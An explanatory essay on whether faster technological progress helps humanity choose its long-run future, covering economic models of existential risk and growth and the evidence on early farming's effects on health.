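# Does More Capable Technology Help Humanity Steer Towards Good Futures?

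## What capability and steering mean, and how to tell whether one helps the other

Compared with nearly everyone who lived before them, most people today are rich, live long, can read, and suffer little from infectious disease. Science and technology account for much of the difference. People often infer from this that a society with more technology should be better able to handle future problems, because it will have better medicines for the next epidemic, more energy, and more money to spend.

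This argument conflates capability with steering. Capability is what people or machines can do with the technology they have, whatever they use it for. Steering is deliberately choosing between long-run outcomes for society and bringing the chosen one about. The record is strong evidence that people can do more, but much weaker evidence that they can better choose where they end up, since everyone can gain new powers without gaining a say in the combined effects of their use.

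Holden Karnofsky, in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, compares the world to a ship. Rowing means advancing science, technology and growth, which gets the ship to its current destination sooner. Steering means looking ahead and making for a better destination. Karnofsky thinks the last couple of hundred years speak for rowing, though his best case for it is partly a confession of ignorance: "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." He thinks someone in the year 0 could not easily have predicted it, and he finds the hundreds of thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution much harder to read. He is less impressed by the record of steering. People have looked for cases where someone foresaw a development more than ten or twenty years off and successfully intervened, and in his view they have not found much. If he is right about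 both records, most of the gains came without anyone steering, so they can hardly show that capability brings steering with it. (He still wants more steering now, because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are easier to see coming than most past developments were.)

### What steering requires

People already steer well on a small scale, as when they plan and put up a building or decide to vaccinate a country and do it. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), an essay on the blog Strange Cities, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas ask what it would take to do the same with larger questions, like what international politics should look like in fifty years. They say some agent or coalition with enough power would have to be farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces as they emerge, care significantly about long-term consequences, and be able to coordinate to carry out what it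 thinks is good.

They judge that the world as a whole falls far short on all three, but they treat this as a matter of degree. The drafters of the US constitution, the campaigners against slavery and the founders of the United Nations all tried to shape the long-term future, and some had a good deal of success. Over decades or longer, all these efforts also had important consequences that nobody expected.

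When people don't deliberately choose an outcome, other things shape it. Some are old choices that have become hard to change, such as legal frameworks and political institutions. Others emerge from many people pursuing smaller aims. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of meat. Shoppers want to eat it, producers respond to that demand, and the result is factory farming, which many of the same people may find repugnant. More capability doesn't fix this by itself, because an improvement such as a better refrigerated lorry serves the factory farm as well as it serves the shopper.

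Many factions with different aims could together meet the conditions for steering, without a single ruler, if they could see trouble coming and agree to avoid it. The essay includes a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate as one possible version. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a good result, because they cover whether anyone chooses the future but not who does or how well. An immortal dictator could meet them too. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect AI to affect steering a great deal, by improving foresight and coordination but possibly also by strengthening the competitive forces that leave little room for choice.

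### When competition settles the matter

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The difference between this future and the one the dominant actors would have picked beforehand, had they been able to, must be both large and persistent. The definition excludes compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied, because the parties would have accepted them. It also excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a consumer market. It doesn't depend on whether the result is good. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which fed more people from the same land and which, on his account, no one chose for humanity.

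Assadi sees three ways of preventing such a future. One is a world government, formed by consent or conquest, which could ban practices that give a military or economic advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Existing international bodies are far from having that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it cannot compel that country by force. Assadi is wary of this route. A world government might become a tyranny, and without foreign rivals it could stagnate for a very long time without consequence. It might also not last, and even a million years of unity would cover only a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

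Strong multilateral coordination would be enough for humanity to steer without a single authority. Assadi takes a small example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, numbered fishing spots far enough apart not to interfere with each other, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves.

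Sovereign states find this harder, even when their leaders are rational. They may not know each other's real strength, and proving it can undermine it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could split the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the first country's share would make it stronger and able to demand more, so the second has reason to reject a bargain that both would otherwise prefer to war. Assadi discusses one remedy, in which each side deposits a large sum with a third party and loses it if it cheats.

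A strong defensive advantage removes the need to agree. If a group can protect itself whatever its neighbours do, it can live in a way that would lose in open competition. The sea may have given the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, this kind of protection by keeping farming peoples away until ships and navigation improved. The islanders' security depended on what other people were unable to do, so someone else's new capability could end it.

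Assadi turns the three safeguards into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

If each of the three safeguards has a 50% chance of arising, given that the earlier ones did not, the chance that none arises is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. He wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. With equal chances at each step, each safeguard would need about a 79% chance to bring the figure below 1%. Being 99% sure of a single safeguard would also be enough.

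The result is a lower bound because a safeguard can exist without being used well. A world government, for example, could still fail to prevent an evolutionary future. The 12.5% figure also assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI systems first. A 20% chance of either happening would lower it to 10%. The weakest premise is probably that a world without safeguards must end in an evolutionary future. If that is only 60% likely, the original 12.5% falls to 7.5%, which is still too large to ignore.

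People today make many choices that should put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them economically. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive edge. Assadi accepts this but offers two reasons why it might not continue. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, so people can afford unprofitable choices, but that could change if growth reaches its limits and population catches up. Second, technology has changed so fast that competition has had little time to eliminate the institutions that do badly at any given level of technology. Both reasons are speculative, as he says of most of his material. If the second is right, fast technological change may be protecting people's freedom to choose for now, without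 making anyone more farsighted.

Elias Schmied argues in *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026) that if welfare would rise on the way to both a good future and displacement, a record of rising welfare does little to show which one is coming. He argues that a dominant group should expect to do better and better for a while even if something is about to displace it. Growth at first works through whichever agents are most useful and rewards them for taking part, so they benefit from the same growth that eventually produces their replacement. His example is chickens, which got food, shelter and larger numbers out of human progress before industrial farming arrived. Schmied does not predict that people will go the same way. The chicken story is a loose analogy, and he admits that ordinary competition between species shows no such pattern, but the point about evidence holds up fairly well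 without it.

### Gains that last

A durable outcome is a benefit or harm that persists after rivals, markets, organisms and institutions have adapted to the change that caused it. For example, the first person in an office to get work email on her phone answers clients in the evening, they notice, and she gets ahead. Her advantage is a short-term gain, because a few years later everyone in the trade has such a phone and clients expect a reply by nine o'clock. The phone also lets her call an ambulance from the roadside. That benefit is durable, since it is no smaller when everyone else has a phone too. The expectation of evening replies may well be a durable harm.

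The philosopher Toby Ord adds a stricter test in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He asks whether the benefit would have come anyway. A scientific discovery may improve every later year, but if someone else would have made it a decade later, the first discoverer has added only ten years of benefit. The roadside call passes the test of adaptation but probably fails Ord's, at least if we are crediting any one inventor, because another company would soon have built the phone. Ord also allows for effects that fade gradually, either to nothing or to a smaller level that then lasts.

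### Four questions to ask of a technology

These ideas suggest four things to find out about any technology:

1. Did it improve foresight?
2. Could those affected make and keep agreements about it?
3. Could a party refuse it without rivals overtaking it?
4. Did the benefit last?

This reference combines parts from Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, Assadi, and Ord into the set. None of them proposes it as a test.

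Better foresight means that people understand the consequences sooner or more accurately, and early enough to act. Extra data alone is not enough. A technology can also worsen foresight by changing the world faster than anyone can study it. Making an agreement and keeping it are separate problems, as the two countries with the 60% bargain discover, and a technology might help with either. It also matters who "those affected" are, because a deal between the main users can leave out the people who bear the harm.

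Refusal is about how much a party loses by turning down a technology. If the loss is small, people who disagree about the technology can make different choices. If it is large, each party may adopt something that all of them would rather do without, and the outcome then depends on whether they can reach an agreement. Because a "no" on refusal is much less worrying where agreements hold, the answers should not be added up like a score.

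Two of the ideas above, world government and caring about the long term, have no question of their own. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so no past technology can have arrived under a world government. Caring about the long term is hard to trace to a particular technology, though a lack of it may still be the best explanation in cases where people saw the danger, had a workable agreement within reach, and did nothing.

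Whether a benefit lasted depends on the time span considered. Ord suggests calling a change to humanity's trajectory lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's whole future, but nobody can yet apply that standard to a technology a few decades or even a few thousand years old. Here, a benefit counts as lasting if it has survived the adaptation that has happened so far, though organisms, rivals and markets may still be adapting.

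## Whether faster progress changes where humanity ends up

One of Toby Ord's tests for a lasting benefit is whether it would have come anyway. The same test applies to progress as a whole. If science, technology and growth all ran a year or a century ahead of schedule, people would get the benefits sooner, but also the new weapons and engineered viruses. Getting all of these sooner may or may not change where humanity ends up.

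### The same events, only earlier

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the sceptical case in essays from 2013 and 2014. He accepts that progress has made life better so far, but objects to the familiar inference that more progress will therefore make the very distant future better too. He still thinks society underrates what growth and technology do for people's welfare, and he would put them first if only the next few generations mattered.

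A pattern is most useful as evidence when nobody knows its cause, and Christiano thinks the cause of this one is clear. Better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop still better technology. If that explains the pattern, we should expect the gains to run out eventually. Christiano borrows a calculation from the economist Robin Hanson. If growth continued at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth enormously more than the whole of modern society. So progress must at some point slow to almost nothing, and people born after that will have much the same technology whether their ancestors got there early or late. On Christiano's view, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant to live through, but in the long run the same things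 would have happened a hundred years sooner.

Speed could still matter if a more advanced society handled its dangers better, but most of the dangers that could permanently change the future are man-made and arrive with the technology. A world that gets better vaccines fifty years early also gets the tools for making new diseases about fifty years early. Christiano therefore cares much more about developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible (differential technology development) than about the overall pace. He allows that fast growth might make people kinder or institutions better, but he finds this speculative. He also argues that if wealth helps a society face a new weapon, it helps just as much when the society took longer to acquire both.

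One reader objected that some threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and visiting aliens, arrive at times that don't depend on how advanced humanity's technology is. Whether humanity survives could therefore depend on how developed it is in the year one arrives. Christiano put the combined chance of these threats at less than 0.01% a year. The reader replied that this is not small, because it comes to nearly 10% over a thousand years.

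The sum is right, but Christiano answered that it measures the wrong thing. Suppose humanity will be safe from asteroids once it reaches a certain level of technology, a thousand years from now. If all progress moves forward by a year, humanity gets there in 999 years, which removes one year of exposure, or 0.01 of a percentage point of risk. The reduction would be about the same if safety were two hundred or five thousand years away. Working on the threats directly looks like much better value, because on these numbers cutting the coming year's natural risk by 1% does about as much good as making the whole world's progress 1% faster for that year, and it should cost far less.

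The reader had a second worry, which the arithmetic doesn't address. People have often sped up progress, but it is hard to find anyone who deliberately changed its direction and could show that the new direction was better. Christiano suggested research on institutions and human decision-making, where he thinks there have been successes. The reader's worry is similar to Karnofsky's complaint about the thin record of steering. It is a reason against relying on a change of direction, but it doesn't make a change of speed any more valuable for the distant future.

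### What happens to the last year

Another reader of Christiano's essay noticed that skipping a year of present-day conditions might add a year at the end of human history, when life could be much better. Whether it does depends on what ends humanity. Ord considers the possibilities in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a short burst of progress that puts everything, including social and moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been.

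If humanity has ten years left and its quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 to 10, the total is 55. If everything happened a year earlier, people would start at 2.

Suppose people would have had ten years, with the value of each year rising steadily from 1 to 10 for a total of 55, and faster progress lets them start at 2 instead. If the end date is fixed, they still have ten years, now valued from 2 to 11, and the total rises to 65. If the end instead comes from an invention that they now reach a year earlier, they have only the nine years valued from 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54. Ord shows that in this second case they lose the first year and gain nothing in return, whatever the shape of the curve, because the new future is the old one without its first year. The average value per year does rise, from 5.5 to 6, but only because the missing year was the worst one.

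If the death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano ended humanity, the date wouldn't depend on how fast we had progressed. Faster progress would bring the end forward if the cause were nuclear war, running out of resources or being slowly stifled by accumulated bureaucracy. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he says explicitly that he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that historians' detailed evidence that progress has made life better doesn't show whether it also brings the end closer.

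If we are unsure whether humanity's end date is fixed, the size of each possible result matters. In the example, an advance gains 10 points if the end is fixed and loses 1 otherwise, so it raises the expected total whenever the chance of a fixed end is above one in eleven. Someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself could therefore still favour the advance, provided life near a fixed end would be much better than life now. Ord lists the value at stake in each case as something that still needs modelling.

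Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually model a future that never ends. However far they shift the curve of progress to the left, it still continues forever on the right. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme that passes its debt along forever. Discounting the future also hides the problem. Someone who gives less weight to later years can prefer the 54 to the 55, but then the only case for progress is that people are impatient.

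### Time spent in danger and danger from each step

In Ord's second case, the catastrophe happens whatever anyone does, and speed only affects the date. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether speed can change the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They measure risk by the hazard rate, which is the chance of such a catastrophe in a given year if humanity has survived until then.

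State risk is danger that accumulates with each year spent at a given level of technology. Countries that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch run some risk of war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Transition risk is the one-time danger of introducing a new technology. A laboratory takes this kind of risk when it makes a virus that has never existed before. Most technologies probably carry both.

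Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous period of technological development, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and is safe afterwards. If the period lasts 100 years at the normal pace of progress, the chance of getting through is 0.998^100, or about 82%. If faster progress shortens it to 50 years and the annual risk stays the same, the chance is about 90%.

Suppose also that the stretch contains ten risky inventions, each with a 2% chance of destroying humanity when it first appears. The chance of surviving all ten is again about 82% at any pace, because the number of inventions is the same. But people in a hurry may test less. If that raises the risk of each invention to 5%, the chance of surviving all ten falls to about 60%.

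| Pace | Survives the years | Survives the ten inventions | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Twice as fast, inventions no riskier | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Twice as fast, each invention at 5% | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Half as fast, inventions harmless | 67% | 100% | 67% |

So doubling the pace helps or hurts depending on what haste does to each invention. The break-even point is just under 3%. The last row shows that slowing down has a price as well. At half the normal pace the world spends 200 years in danger, and it would have to make all ten inventions completely harmless just to get back to where it started. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how much riskier haste makes an invention.)

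For state risk alone, Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a general result. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). They rewrite the sum so that it runs over levels of technology A instead of years:

X = ∫ (hazard at level A) ÷ (speed of progress at level A) dA

Each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time spent there to X, so going faster shrinks every contribution. If X is finite, any acceleration improves the chance of survival, even if it brings more dangerous levels sooner. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, though a permanent one could make X finite. Stopping for good is fatal in this setting, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, about 37% of such worlds last a thousand years, and about one in 22,000 lasts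 ten thousand.

One thought experiment resets the world to 1924. That world might be safer in any given year than the present one, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough replays would end badly.

### Why the danger might rise and then fall

The result helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. Technology seems to have raised the hazard so far, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why this trend might reverse. People who are already comfortable lose little by giving up some consumption, and they have a better future to protect, so they should be willing to pay more for safety than poor people.

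In the model, a planner decides each year what fraction x of possible consumption people get. The rest goes to safety, which includes forgoing dangerous products. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in the main simulation, doubling A doubles the hazard if people still consume all they can. If they instead hold consumption at its old level and put all the new output into safety, x halves and so does the hazard. The hazard falls because β is larger than α. If it weren't, no affordable amount of safety spending could keep up with the danger, and the speed of growth would make no difference to survival.

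At first the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard climbs. Once wealth passes a certain level, the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. How fast the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The model sets it at 1.5, in line with common estimates.

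In one model, today's hazard is about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a roughly 65% chance of long-run survival. If technology leaps ten years ahead overnight, the yearly hazard jumps from 0.10% to 0.12%, and people alive at the time might well conclude that the leap was a mistake. But the world skips ten years of exposure, so its chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain for ten years of progress. Several of the model's settings were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

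Spending on safety also changes the answer for transition risk, because some protections cover many dangers at once. Testing waste water for new diseases helps against every risky biology laboratory in operation, so it protects against more when ten laboratories run at the same time than when they run one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ζ for how steeply the yearly danger rises with the pace of invention. At ζ = 1 the risk per invention is the same at any speed, and the rise from 2% to 5% in the worked example corresponds to a ζ of about 2.3. Without a policy response, speeding up does harm whenever ζ is above 1. With an ideal response already under way, a brief acceleration does harm only when ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for β = 2 and γ = 1.5. This much higher threshold depends on protection being shared, which isn't the case for safety equipment that each laboratory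 has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

### Rivalry and the price of safety

Aschenbrenner shared a first draft of the argument in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Carl Shulman, a catastrophic risk researcher, replied that treating safety as a single decision for the whole world was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner acting for everybody would never have built nuclear arsenals, because it would not pay for weapons to destroy both sides' cities. It would also have prepared after SARS and stopped COVID-19 early. Real governments represent only a fraction of the people at risk, and politicians care more about their own careers. States also buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they still fear this when they become rich.

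A defender of the model answered that impatience was probably the bigger failing, since people today neglect everyone who will live later. Shulman thought more patience could make rivalry worse, because there is more to fight over if the winner gets to shape the whole future. During the few years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war on the grounds that totalitarianism might otherwise last.

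Even if Shulman is right, the years spent in a dangerous state still add up, whoever is in charge. But his objection removes the main reason to expect the danger to fall, and if it never falls, X is infinite and speed changes only the date of the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the 2024 paper that bad enough policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for the view that policy is far from ideal. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive now, already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do. So getting richer has not been enough to make governments buy safety, even where it is worth the money.

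The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall at all. In *High risk, low reward* he examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Without that drop, if the risk stays at 20% a century forever, the expected future is worth only about four centuries like this one. According to a summary of the paper, he objects to the growth argument because the early model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Cutting consumption is easier than giving up technology, since people can't easily forget how to make a virus.

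Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model withstands this objection because technology raises the hazard directly in it. That answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but their argument still requires β to be larger than α, meaning that giving up consumption must reduce danger faster than new technology adds to it. This seems reasonable for pollution, but if a small group could make a weapon cheaply, it is much less obvious how the rest of the world would protect itself by consuming less.

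### When protection follows the calendar

Christiano's critic described dangers that depend on calendar time rather than on technological progress. Safety measures can also depend on calendar time, and then faster progress can be fatal. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard grows with technology, but safety measures divide it by (1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk comes to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because the same safety measures improve too slowly to offset the faster technology.

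In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Slowing development adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each step forward unchanged, so delay is useful only if people learn something from it. In Gan's model, a laboratory spends its computing power on safety research first and on more capable systems afterwards. Because computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts work on more capable systems a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. One version of this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8% depends on a minimum productivity for safety research that nobody has been able to confirm.

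### Whether standing still is safe

The economist Charles Jones reaches different conclusions because he starts from transition risk alone. In his "Russian roulette" model of 2016 and his AI model of 2024, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe them, each advance carries a risk of catastrophe, and a society that stops advancing is perfectly safe. If γ is above 1, the best plan is to develop up to a certain level and then stop. How quickly the society reaches that level doesn't affect its chance of surviving. In a more elaborate 2016 model, Jones has inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, growth in this model is not bad in itself, but it takes inventors' time away from safety.

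In the comments on the 2019 draft, riceissa and Trammell discussed whether halting growth would be safe in the real world. riceissa cited Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and calculated that excluding technologies that don't exist yet would leave between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that the 19% mostly reflects future inventions. He guessed that if the current risk is 1% a century, most of it comes from things like existing nuclear stockpiles, and halting growth might reduce it only to 0.8%.

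Both can be right, because they compare different things. Suppose a world that stops progress faces a 0.8% risk every century forever, while a world that continues faces a 19% risk in the next century and is then completely safe. The world that stopped is more likely to have survived at any point in the first 2,600 years or so, and less likely after that. If the other world's risk never falls below 0.8% a century, its chance of having survived never catches up.

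A pause also does much less harm than a permanent halt. On the same numbers, waiting a century lowers the chance of survival by 0.8%, which is offset if the extra time reduces the later 19% risk to about 18.3%. But the simulation in the 2024 paper uses a present hazard of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, ten times what Trammell supposed on the forum. At that level, waiting a century lowers the chance of survival by nearly 10%, and the wait would have to make the dangerous century about half as dangerous to offset the loss.

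### The assumptions that decide the answer

The size of today's state risk is therefore one of the most important assumptions. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, but above it people have to choose between faster consumption growth and lower risk. The worked example also has a safest speed, which depends on how steeply faster progress raises the risk of each invention.

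The effect of faster progress also depends on whether the danger ever falls. If it doesn't, Christiano and Ord are right that faster progress only changes when the same ending comes. If it does fall, that will be because people reduced it, and the optimistic case depends on protection arriving faster when technology does. Research tools may well speed up both technology and protection, but treaties and inspections take years of negotiation, which better laboratories don't obviously shorten.

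## The spread of farming

About 12,000 years ago, some hunter-gatherers began to grow part of their food. People in at least six other places later did the same without any known contact, and today almost everyone lives on farmed food. Farming greatly increased human capability, because a given area of land feeds many more people when farmed than when foraged. Yet many of the first farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and to have worked harder for each meal.

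### How farming could spread without making life better

A technology can spread without improving its users' lives if it helps groups grow and fight. According to Assadi, farming peoples had larger populations, so they tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die.

Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. When the first 100 people start farming, they could in principle grow far more than they eat. If their numbers then rise by 0.5% a year, there are 1,000 of them after about 460 years, and each has no more food than a forager had. Population growth has absorbed the whole surplus. They also can't go back, because foraging would feed only one in ten of them. Meanwhile the 100 foragers in the next valley have acquired 1,000 neighbours. (The numbers are invented, but nothing in the process requires anyone to be better off.)

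Farmers probably also had more children. Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggests in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers* (2011) that children were easier to raise once people moved around less. He adds that grain stores and livestock are easy to loot, which may have led farmers to arm themselves and then push out their neighbours. In the central Mediterranean, early farmers had smaller bodies and shorter gaps between births. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that both may have happened because energy went into having children instead of growth.

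Assadi cites Patricia Lambert's 2009 article, *Health versus Fitness*, on the poor health of early farmers, while Bowles cites it on how population growth helped farming spread. Both can be true because a group can become less healthy and still outgrow its neighbours if it has more surviving offspring, which is what biologists mean by fitness.

Early farmers could still return to foraging, and some groups did. People do better by foraging when few of them share the land. As the population grows, each extra forager finds less, while each extra farmer does about as well as the last as long as there is spare land. According to *Spread of the cycles*, farming therefore becomes worthwhile only above a certain population density, and people have reason to give it up if the density falls below that level.

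### Whether farming was an easier way to eat

The traditional explanation is that people took up farming because it gave them more food for their work. Bowles tested this by estimating how many kilocalories foragers and farmers got per hour of labour. He used archaeological data and figures on recent foragers and on farmers with only hand tools. He counted all the work needed to produce food, including grinding the grain and growing the part of the harvest that rots in storage or is saved for seed.

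Bowles estimates that farmers got about 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foragers about 1,662. At those rates, a family that eats 10,000 kilocalories a day needs about six hours of foraging or 9.6 hours of farming. Allowing for risk and for the months between planting and eating lowers the farmers' return from 63% of the foragers' to 58%. Farming is riskier because a drought hurts every farmer in a village at once, while a forager who has a bad day can share a neighbour's catch.

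These figures are rough. Bowles had data on only a few foraging groups, whose returns varied widely, and one of his two statistical tests shows a clear difference while the other is borderline. But most of the known biases should make early farming look more productive, relative to foraging, than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers did, and recent foragers live on poorer land because farmers took the best land. The estimate is decent evidence that early farming wasn't easier than foraging, but much weaker evidence that it was three-fifths as productive.

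Someone could still do well by farming a little. A forager who plants a small plot can skip the wild foods that take the most work and keep hunting deer. But once she farms most of what she eats, she does worse by farming more, because the wild foods she still hunts or gathers are the best ones, and to replace them she would have to plant worse ground or walk further to it. This makes full-time farming harder to explain than part-time farming. In a Santa Fe Institute (2011) press release, Bowles says farming "certainly wasn't a better mouse trap". He suggests that a few groups in unusual places did well as full-time farmers, and that farming then spread through their numbers and military strength.

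### What the skeletons show

In 1995 the anthropologist Clark Spencer Larsen reviewed evidence from skeletons around the world and found that farmers had more signs of disease in their bones and teeth than foragers did. Their growth had also changed, and their skeletons had become less robust as they moved around less. In a later global review, described in *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (2011), Amanda Mummert and her colleagues found that height and health both declined when people turned to farming, whatever the region or crop.

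Height is a common measure of health because children who are underfed or often ill tend to end up shorter. But height also depends heavily on genes, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers were genetically taller than the farmers who came after them. Farming came to Europe largely through migration, according to *Ancient genomics*, so skeletons could have become shorter simply because shorter people moved in.

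Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both DNA and a height estimate from the long bones. They predicted each person's height from the combined effects of many gene variants associated with height in modern Europeans. Relative to these predictions, the 46 people from the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the 23 who lived before it. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. Heights then recovered, and by the Iron Age people were about 3.3 cm taller than the early farmers, again relative to the predictions.

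The result is fragile, as Marciniak and colleagues acknowledge. The genetic score explains only about 8% of the variation in height, so differences in ancestry could still account for part of the gap. When they add ancestry to the analysis, the gap shrinks to 2.8 cm, and chance would produce a gap that large 12% of the time. They think this correction goes too far because it partly counts the same genetic effects twice. They also cite an earlier study by Cox and colleagues that found similar heights among the last foragers and the first farmers. That study had 1,159 height estimates but mostly lacked DNA from the same people. Signs of childhood stress in bones and teeth also don't match the pattern in height. Marciniak and colleagues found at least one such sign in 14 of 18 Neolithic skeletons, but also in 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age, when heights had already recovered.

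Other work mostly agrees with the main result. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery, based on 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* summarises later research as mostly confirming a decline in height, though in a few places height stayed the same or increased slightly. It lists famine, a narrower diet and more infection as the likely causes. Jackes, Lubell and Meiklejohn, in *Healthy but mortal*, question whether researchers know as much about this as the literature implies. Health probably got worse in many places, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

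### Storing food for the hungry season

The economist Andrea Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), gives a reason people might have accepted less food. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit had made the seasons more extreme, and by 12,000 years ago the Northern Hemisphere had larger seasonal swings in sunlight than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. A band of foragers could keep moving to wherever food was in season, or it could settle next to a store of wild food and eat from it through the lean months. Settlers lost access to food elsewhere, but they no longer went hungry every winter.

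In Matranga's model, a band has one good month and one bad month, and it compares its options by multiplying the amounts of food it gets in the two months, so near-starvation in one month counts heavily. If a band that moves around gets 1.8 units of food in July and 0.5 in December, while a settled band can eat 1 unit in each month, the settlers get 13% less food in total but are better off, because 1 × 1 is more than 1.8 × 0.5. If the seasons are milder and the moving band gets 1.5 and 0.8, moving is better.

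Bones give some support for this. When a child starves and then recovers, the renewed growth can leave a mark called a Harris line inside the bone. People in the central Ohio Valley became about 3 cm shorter when they started to farm, but their average number of Harris lines fell from eleven to four. The number fell markedly in five of the seven before-and-after comparisons that Matranga cites. This suggests that foragers ate well on average but went hungry for part of the year.

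Once people lived beside a food store, starting to grow more of what they stored was a small change. Matranga checks four predictions against each of the seven places where farming began independently, and they hold in 22 of the 28 cases. The failures include Mexico and eastern North America, where people began growing crops before they settled down, the reverse of the order he proposes. He also finds that places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger took up farming 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier, depending on the estimate.

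### Did anyone choose it?

If Matranga is right, the first steps towards farming were sensible choices by people who could see the immediate benefits. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition* similarly describes a series of small steps that each gave people a little more control over their plant food. But these people were choosing to have enough to eat the next winter, and they could not have known that their descendants would be too numerous to live without farming.

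Farming must also have required some agreement, because there is little point in planting a field if the neighbours will eat the crop. WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports a later theory from Bowles that links farming to property rights. Although people in a village can agree on who owns a harvest, the peoples of a continent had no way to decide together whether to farm.

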